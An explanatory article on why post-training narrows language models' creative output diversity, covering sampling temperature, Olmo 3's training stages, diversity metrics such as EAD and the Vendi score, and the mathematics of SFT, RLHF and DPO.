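# Why it is hard to train language models for creative diversity

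## What varied output means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. This further training, called post-training, usually makes the model's answers more useful and more often correct, but it also tends to make them more alike. For example, ten requests for a story about a lighthouse may produce ten stories with the same plot. Researchers call a marked drop in variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse".

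Developers who want both the usefulness and the variety face three obstacles. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, needs a numerical score, and it is hard to write a rule that scores interesting departures from the usual answer high and merely odd ones low. Developers also have to divide training between answers that already earn a reward (exploitation) and unlikely answers that might earn a larger one (exploration). Finally, each round of training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and safety tests on the old weights don't cover the new ones.

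### Probabilities, samples and temperature

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Unless the software always picks the most likely token, each answer is a random draw, so one answer is poor evidence about the model. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had learned this from experience, and one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT to find rare behaviour.

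Suppose a prompt asks for the opening of a lighthouse story, and the model has only five openings to choose from. The middle column below gives their probabilities.

| Opening | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm rolls in | 67.7% | 50% | 34.3% |
| The keeper finds a letter | 21.3% | 25% | 24.3% |
| A ship fails to arrive | 6.7% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| The lighthouse is for sale | 2.1% | 6.25% | 12.1% |
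| The lamp starts to talk | 2.1% | 6.25% | 12.1% |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.35 | 1.88 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of openings | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the probabilities p. Entropy is zero when one opening has all the probability and reaches its maximum, here 2.32 bits, when all five are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of openings. At temperature 1, the five unequal openings are as varied as about 3.7 equally likely ones.

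Temperature is a setting that the user or developer chooses when the model generates text, and it does not change the model's weights. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Real systems do this at every token, but the table applies it to whole openings for simplicity. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely openings, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

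The two rarest openings represent the long tail, the many outputs that each have a low probability. In sixteen draws, the talking lamp has a 64% chance of appearing at least once at temperature 1, and a 29% chance at temperature 0.6. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely options whose probabilities together reach a set share and discards the rest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drew sixteen answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With those settings the talking lamp would never appear, because the three most likely openings already account for 95.8% of the probability at that temperature. The paper used the same settings for every model, although the base model's developers recommend temperature 1. Measured variety therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

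### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) after each stage of training. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the usual order of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues list the data for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

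Pre-training uses raw text, in this case 6 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more from a second mixture and a phase that lengthens the text the model can handle at once. At each position, training adjusts the weights to raise p, the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p. Writers continue similar beginnings in many different ways, and this average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. The resulting base model continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions.

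Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. It uses the same measure as before, though some recipes, such as the one in *SPT* (2026), apply it only to the assistant's part of the text. Olmo 3 has two main lines at this stage, Think and Instruct. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned weights and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The resulting model answers in the manner of its examples, with whatever variety those examples had.

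Preference training takes in pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. The judge may be a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements and then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model that training starts from. The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model, and needs no separate reward model. Olmo 3's DPO training used about 200,000 preference pairs for the Think model and 260,000 for the Instruct model. After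 this training, a model more often gives the sort of answer the judges chose.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses prompts whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. In GRPO, the method that Olmo 3 adapts, the model samples a group of answers to one prompt, the checker scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts and dropped the KL penalty at this stage. The resulting model is more often right on its first attempt. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes RLVR as a technique for domains where developers can construct prompts with verifiable answers, which they cannot do for a request such as writing a lighthouse story.

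Some models skip stages of training. The Olmo developers also trained a set of models called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can use these models to see what happens to variety without SFT and preference training.

### Kinds of variety

Papers on this subject use the word "diversity" for several things. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts six studies of post-training by what they compared, and hardly any two match. Kirk and colleagues (2024) looked at how much summaries varied in wording and meaning, both within a prompt and across prompts. Murthy and colleagues (2025) looked at the associations a model expressed while simulating different personas. Lake and colleagues (2025) looked at how much repeated answers to one question differed and how many perspectives a single answer contained. They found that alignment lowered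 the first and raised the second, so on their evidence, whether alignment "reduces diversity" depends on which of the two is meant.

The most important distinction is between variation in wording and variation in meaning. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls these form, which covers vocabulary and sentence patterns, and content. Two programs, for example, can share almost no lines and still compute the same thing. Varying only in form is harmless for factual and reasoning tasks, as Dhingra points out, because the user wants one correct result and does not mind how it is phrased. A novelist looking for ideas wants semantic diversity (answers that differ in meaning) and gains little from the same plot phrased six ways.

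Variety among answers to one prompt is also separate from variety across prompts. If a model has exactly one opening for each story prompt, but a different one for every prompt, its output looks varied across a thousand prompts, but a user who repeats a prompt gets the same opening twice. A model that draws at random from the same ten stock openings, whatever the prompt, would look varied to a user who repeats a request but monotonous to anyone who reads its answers to many prompts. Diversity collapse usually refers to a loss of variety among repeated answers to the same prompt.

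Some variation is unwanted because it comes from errors, as when a model answers the same sum with 102, 112 and 92. Karouzos and colleagues account for this by measuring variety twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones. If only the first figure falls, the lost variety came from mistakes. Errors are harder to separate out in open-ended writing, because someone has to judge which answers are good, and a measure that ignores quality can rate incoherent text as highly varied. In one experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), training aimed at diversity increased the measured distance between runs because the models had begun to repeat different nonsense tokens in each run.

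The right amount of variety depends on the task, and sometimes on the part of the answer. In Dhingra's example, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, and the answer should keep strictly to established facts and safe doses while offering a broad range of treatments.

### Three measures

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD, measures wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. The older Distinct score divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the total number, C, and so marks down long texts, in which common words inevitably come round again. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different n-grams that one would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

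EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

They compared both scores with crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems, which is a small sample. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. The correction also does little for small samples of text. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens contain 8,000 tokens in total. If these were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of different tokens would be about 7,690, so the correction changes the score by 4%. Papers also define V differently, so their EAD values are best not compared directly. Karouzos and colleagues use the size of the model's vocabulary for every n-gram length from one to five and average the results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power n, which leaves almost no correction for n-grams longer than a single token.

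Mean embedding distance is intended to measure how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when the embeddings are identical and close to 1 when the answers are barely related.

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapt a measure from ecology to express variety as an effective number of different answers. The calculation starts with a square table of the similarity of every answer to every other, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly dissimilar, and divides it by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of the resulting table are never negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, as with the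 lighthouse openings. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all wholly dissimilar.

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than an average distance. If a large sample splits into equal groups of identical answers, and the groups have nothing in common, the mean distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8, the same as the number of groups. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, because it doesn't measure how good the answers are.

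Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures by varying how many topics a dataset had, how evenly its items were spread across them and how far apart the topics were. They recommend against mean distance, the most common choice, and rank the Vendi score second overall, behind Graph Entropy. Their datasets held 10,000 items each, so it is uncertain how well the ranking applies to sixteen answers to one prompt. They also found that a measure can behave differently when the embedding model changes. This caution applies to both semantic figures in Karouzos and colleagues' study, because they come from the same embeddings.

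A small case shows how far wording and meaning can come apart. Suppose a model returns these four openings:

- An old keeper climbed his tower during the storm.
- While gales raged, one elderly lighthouseman went upstairs.
- Up spiral steps trudged a grey-haired watchman as winds howled.
- Amid tempestuous weather, some aged lamplighter ascended.

None of the 34 words is repeated, so EAD is 1, its maximum, if each word counts as one token. Yet all four openings describe the same man on the same stairs. If we assume the embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.9, the mean distance is 0.1 and the Vendi score is 1.4. Four unrelated openings that also repeat no words would have the same EAD, but with an assumed similarity of 0.2, their mean distance would be 0.8 and their Vendi score 3.8. Karouzos and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch in real stories. Between the base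 model and the finished Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

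## Where in training variety is lost, and how supervised fine-tuning removes it

Early accounts of diversity collapse blamed RLHF. "Mysteries of mode collapse", published on LessWrong in November 2022 by a pseudonymous writer, janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer time after time, even when asked for a random number, and attributed this to RLHF. Janus soon posted a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate answers written by people and model answers that raters had given top marks.

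In a controlled comparison first released in 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that their RLHF models wrote less varied summaries than their SFT models, both for a single prompt and across prompts. On instruction following, they found no meaningful difference. They compared RLHF with SFT, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. Measuring that requires a checkpoint from every stage of one model's training, which Olmo 3 provides.

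### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints: the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. They tested them on 15 tasks covering summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers deleted this text before measuring, so the figures describe only the final answers.

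The table shows how mean embedding distance changed at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks. Each change is given as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so sixteen answers from a finished model held fewer than two distinct meanings on average. The sampling settings do not explain the gap, because the base model was even more varied at its recommended temperature. Its distance of 0.32 is about 11% lower than its distance at that temperature.

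The −38 in the Instruct row is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT weights, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and its own SFT raised that to 62%. The examples in this second round came from several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while the first round's came from two. DPO, which favours the kind of answer that judges chose, then removed almost exactly the 24 points that the second round had restored.

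The recovery was uneven. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distance rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On stories it rose only from 0.240 to 0.276, against 0.540 in the base model, and on two instruction-following and chat tasks it fell further. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method, and they recommend drawing examples from many models. The evidence for this is suggestive, but the two lines also differ in answer format, in their preference pairs and in the number of times they went through SFT. A direct test would change only the number of teachers, which the researchers leave to future work.

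RL-Zero's 93% came with lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50–61% correctly on the first attempt, against 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety. The RL stage of the Instruct line removed 37 points on GSM8K alone, because a checkable reward concentrates probability on the solution that succeeds most often. The RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's variety in stories, but no reward in their training concerned stories. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so quality stayed about the same too.

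The Vendi score of the Think and Instruct models' stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, yet GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferred them to the base model's stories in 97% of comparisons. SFT accounted for most of both changes. It removed 56 of the 63 points that Think lost and 49 of the 63 that Instruct lost, and after this stage the judge already preferred their stories in 97% and 93% of comparisons, respectively. The base model is easy to beat because it does not reliably follow prompts. A judge that reads two stories at a time also cannot detect that a model has told the same story sixteen times. Karouzos and colleagues treat these judgements as supplementary because language models have known weaknesses as judges of creative work. Still, it is plausible that individual stories improved while the collection became repetitive.

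To test whether written-out reasoning makes the answers of Think models more alike, the researchers made the models skip it. Variety barely changed on most tasks, and on stories the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245. They conclude that the collapse lies in the weights and that no change of format at generation time restores the lost variety. This conclusion holds for stories and most other tasks, but the summarization results do not fit it. On one summarization dataset the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on another it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. However, the share of comparisons that these summaries won against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% on the first dataset and from 98% to 50% on the second, so much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries.

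### Why SFT narrows a model

The loss that SFT shares with pre-training is called cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the examples + KL(examples ‖ model)

The entropy of the examples is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the KL term, which is zero when the model matches the examples exactly. Suppose 90 of 100 example lighthouse stories open with a storm and the other ten open with a letter. A model that fits them perfectly gives the storm 90% and the letter 10%. The talking-lamp opening, which had 6.25% under the base model, drops to zero, because any probability left on an opening absent from the examples raises the loss, and the loss contains no term for preserving the base model's variety.

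More examples do not add much variety if they all come from similar sources. The Think line's two teacher models had related training histories, so even a perfect imitation of them would be narrow, however many examples they produced. Human-written examples are also narrow when a developer's guidelines make the writers sound alike.

But imitation does not explain everything. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one stock story to its source in training data. They gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% contained a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven core words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper and clockmaker. They could look for the source because one of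 the models, Olmo 3, has public training data.

They found surprisingly little. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 4 times in the fiction that Olmo 3 saw in pre-training. In the stories in its post-training data the rate is 52.7, and in the generated stories 2,428. Post-training data is thus the richest source of the name, but the models use it about 46 times as often as that data does. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3.8% contain any core word. The share rises from stage to stage:

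| Training stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency does not explain the pattern. They speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaving generic tales about lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this. The overall share may also understate the role of copying. Cross-entropy training fits the proportions for each kind of prompt, and many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters. If the core words are much more common in answers to prompts that simply ask for a story, a model that copies faithfully would use them far more than 3.8% of the time on such prompts. Sorting the training stories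 by type of request would help show whether this is the case. On present evidence, SFT supplied most of the examples with core words, but such examples made up a larger share of the data in the later stages, which may have amplified the words.

### When the examples are as varied as people

If SFT copies the spread of its examples, varied examples should make a model more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with answers from people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

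C(p) = sum of p(a)² over all answers a

For long answers, which almost never match exactly, they replace exact coincidence with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and take its average. The collision ratio compares the model with the target population:

R = C(model) / C(target)

When R is 1, the model repeats itself as often as the population it is supposed to represent. It repeats itself more often when R is above 1 and less often when R is below 1. If the probabilities for the lighthouse openings at temperature 1 describe how human writers begin, the human collision probability is 0.336. A model with the probabilities listed for temperature 0.6 has a collision probability of 0.509, so its R is 1.52. With those listed for temperature 2, R is 0.70.

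SFT on limited data can miss in either direction. Averaged over many training runs, the expected ratio is

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × alignment) / C(target)

Variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ from run to run, and bias is the average model's probabilities minus the target's. Both push the ratio up. Alignment is the sum of each answer's bias times its target probability. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to answers people commonly give, and it can then outweigh the other terms and leave the model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues produced errors of both signs by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

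They also proved a limit on the size of the error:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The proof uses the fact that a collision probability is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over pairs of answers. Two collision probabilities therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. That divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the bound is the square root of the single-answer divergence. In the lighthouse example with R at 1.52, the single-answer divergence is 0.101 (using natural logarithms), so the bound is 0.32, and the actual gap is 0.17.

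Since SFT lowers this KL divergence, a model that comes close enough to the human distribution must also come close to human variety. This requirement is strict for long texts because KL divergence adds up over tokens. In a 500-token story, an average excess of only 0.002 per token gives a total of 1, at which point the bound no longer limits the collision gap.

The experiments with human data are more informative than the bound. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on responses to three large social surveys, and compared each model's answers with those of real respondents from the same demographic group. Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of 1, the human level, on every survey. Training on fewer examples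 could do harm, as with the fourth model, which had started near the human level but rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. On accepted solutions to programming problems, two models started out too varied and two not varied enough, with median ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, and all four moved towards 1.

These results fit the Olmo 3 study better than the paper's title suggests. In both studies, SFT moved each model's variety towards that of its training examples, and the Think line's examples were narrow. The survey experiments also suggest that the loss is reversible, because their starting models had already gone through post-training.

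These experiments do not show that SFT makes creative writing both varied and good, and none of them involved stories. The ratio R also doesn't measure which answers a model gives. If people choose evenly among three good openings and a model chooses evenly among three incoherent ones, R is exactly 1. Even in the programming experiment, a generated program only had to parse as valid Python, whether or not it solved the problem. Survey questions are also an unusually favourable case, because they have a short list of possible answers and thousands of respondents, and a novelist's prompt has neither.

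### Was the lost variety only error?

If post-training only removed a base model's mistakes, measured variety would fall but users would lose nothing. Karouzos and colleagues tested this possibility on six tasks by comparing the embedding distance among all sixteen answers with the distance among only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

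| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requests with checkable rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
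| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The objection is nearly right on HumanEval but mostly wrong on IFEval. The paper's own estimates of how much of the fall in variety is real narrowing follow much the same order, from under 10% on HumanEval through 57–64% on mathematics to 83% on IFEval. The exception is MBPP, where the paper describes 38% of the fall as real narrowing but its measurements give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The paper may have swapped the two shares, since 38% is the part of Instruct's fall that disappears along with the errors. A comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. Among working MBPP programs, the average structural distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct.

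The method's weakness is that it needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the base model's figures come from the prompts it found easier, while a finished model's figures include harder ones. The problem is worst on HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14% of the problems in sixteen tries. Narrowing among correct answers doesn't hurt someone who needs only one, but it makes any method that relies on comparing several attempts less useful. Taking the majority answer out of sixteen raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, while Think, which started much higher, gained 0.4 points.

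Two other groups have raised the objection for open-ended tasks. Lake and colleagues argue that alignment mostly removes irrelevant or unhelpful material and combines information that a base model spreads over several answers into one long answer. This defence is reasonable for a question about the causes of a war, but weaker for fiction, where one story cannot contain six alternative plots. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only answers that passed a quality threshold and found that preference-tuned models produced more semantic variety than base or SFT models.

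Their finding is compatible with narrowing among correct answers because the two calculations measure different things. Suppose a base model gives two good answers in sixteen, each of a different kind, and a finished model gives fifteen good answers of three kinds. The base model's good answers differ more on average, but the finished model still gives a user more good options. Having more correct answers does not always make up for their sameness, however. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's sixteen answers were correct, and those had a Vendi score of 1.7. About fifteen of Think's sixteen answers were correct, and those had a score of 1.3.

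### Fiction measured against human writers

Stories have no answer key, so we cannot separate the removal of errors from the loss of valid variety in the same way. We can instead compare model stories with human ones. If post-training only removed a base model's errors, the variety of its fiction should move towards that of human fiction and stop there.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two less selective sources. They cut each story at four points between 40% and 90% of its length and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue it, five times per cut. They then compared the continuations with the human endings. For *The New Yorker* the results were:

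| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the changes in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by the mean change. It is high when a story stays on one subject and then switches abruptly, and low when it moves on in even steps. Emotion changed in the same way as style. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of human endings, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of human endings, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's.

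The base model was erratic, and much of the variation that SFT removed was excess. But by the last checkpoint, the model's styles varied only about half as much as those of human writers. Li and colleagues argue that this is not simply the effect of good editing, which also cuts melodrama and steadies prose, because the finished model ends up further from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of their three sources, than from the other two. The model also stopped adapting to the stories it was continuing. Human stories from the three sources had clearly different styles, but the final model's continuations of them were almost indistinguishable from one another.

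In this study, more of the loss came after SFT than in the Olmo 3 study. Among the five continuations of the same opening, variance in style fell to 83% of the base level at SFT and to about 40% at DPO. The two studies used models of different sizes, and this one measured style while the Olmo 3 study measured meaning. A long opening also fixes much of a story's subject in advance. The base model received only the opening, while the later checkpoints were also instructed to continue it, so the change of prompt may account for part of the drop from base to SFT, but not the drop from SFT to DPO. Li and colleagues do not say whether readers would notice or mind the reduced variation in style.

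### Training losses that protect rare patterns

If cross-entropy is part of the cause, a different loss might help. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) describe two ways SFT removes variety. The model can fail to learn patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning examples, which they call "ignorance", or lose patterns from pre-training that are absent from those examples, which they call "forgetting".

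Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed a loss called GEM in 2024 to reduce forgetting. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it has the same effect on the weights as applying cross-entropy to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, taken at a temperature β between 0 and 1. Training fits the sharpened copy to the examples, so the model's actual probabilities can stay flatter. If the examples had the proportions in the temperature 1 column of the lighthouse table and β were 0.5, a perfectly trained model would end up with the probabilities in the temperature 2 column.

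Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM does more than raise the temperature, although it looks like a compute-heavy way to do only that. They say that real fine-tuning stops well before the perfect fit, and that by then GEM has given the model different weights than cross-entropy would have.

If a model hasn't learned rare tokens well, training should emphasize them more. Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct token. With γ = 2, a token at 90% has only 0.03 times its usual influence on the weights, while a token at 10% has 1.22 times and one at 1% has 1.07 times. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore change it little. Focal loss also slightly favours moderately unlikely tokens over nearly impossible ones, which are more often errors in the data.

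Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (tempered focal), applies the focal weighting to GEM's sharpened cross-entropy. They calculate the weight from the model's ordinary probabilities, because the sharpened ones would make rare tokens look even rarer and exaggerate their weight. They fine-tuned nine models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, most on general instructions and three on worked mathematics. They then tested the models on tasks including stories, short constrained prompts and a benchmark of distinct answers. They report that ordinary SFT narrowed the models' output and that TOFU gave more variety at similar quality. The training was light, with small add-on weights for compressed models, so it is uncertain how well the gain would carry over to an Olmo-sized run with millions of examples.

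This approach is in some tension with the survey experiments, in which plain cross-entropy was enough. When thousands of people have answered the same question, their answers already have the right spread, and a loss that flattens the model further would make its answers too varied. Instruction datasets usually give only one answer per prompt, so the spread of good alternatives is found only in the base model's distribution. A loss that preserves this spread makes more sense for those datasets. The next training stage can still undo the gain, as DPO did in the Instruct line.

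## How training on human preferences favours typical answers

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution of its examples, so varied examples can keep its answers varied. Preference training instead raises the average score of the model's answers, and a model can get a high average by giving one well-liked answer every time. The KL penalty counteracts this to a degree that depends on its strength relative to the differences in reward.

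### From judgements to a reward

To turn judges' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(judge chooses A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a judge chooses A is 50%. It rises to 52.5% if A's reward is higher by 0.1, and to 73% if it is higher by 1. The gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge chooses A, so if judges choose A three times out of four, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

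Developers train the reward model by minimising the negative log probability it assigns to the judges' choices. The reward model can then score answers that no judge has seen, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if only the average reward counts, this process aims for a model that gives all the probability to the best answer, or shares it among answers that tie for best. The average weights each answer's reward by its probability, so putting any probability on even a slightly worse answer lowers it.

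This is a flaw in the objective itself. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum would be the same even if training could search every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that someone who wants a summary may care only about the best one, but argue that a spread of answers is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

### What the penalty changes

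The KL penalty changes the optimum. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, the RLHF objective is average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the best possible model for it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. Collecting terms turns the whole objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The trained model has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

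Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that the penalty explains why RLHF can preserve the original model's fluency and diversity. The formula gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, but that probability may be so small that a user would never see the answer.

DPO aims at the same π* without a reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives the practical motive: reliable reward models are hard to train, and a poor one can spoil the model that learns from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

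r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two language models:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Suppose judges choose A over B three times out of four and β is 0.1. To fit that preference, training must multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, because the loss multiplies the logarithm of that factor by only 0.1. Training with a reward model leads to the same ratio.

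The two routes match exactly only if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data cover the possible answers well. If the data contain only one judgement for a pair, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however large the ratio grows. How far the model moves then depends on β, when training stops and what the model learns from other pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, leaves open how well a DPO-trained model generalises beyond its data compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

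### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z again:

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation to examine whether the target of training is itself varied. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, their log probabilities under the target differ by 100 at β = 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common. The better-scoring answer is then e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other, even though judges would choose it only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model.

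With the same gap and β = 0.1, the ratio is e, or 2.7 to 1, and with β = 1 it is 1.1 to 1. The ratio depends on the reward gap divided by β, so we can't interpret a value of β without knowing the scale of the rewards. A gap of 0.1 is large if rewards run from 0 to 1, as they often do with automatic checkers, but small for a reward model whose scores differ by several points.

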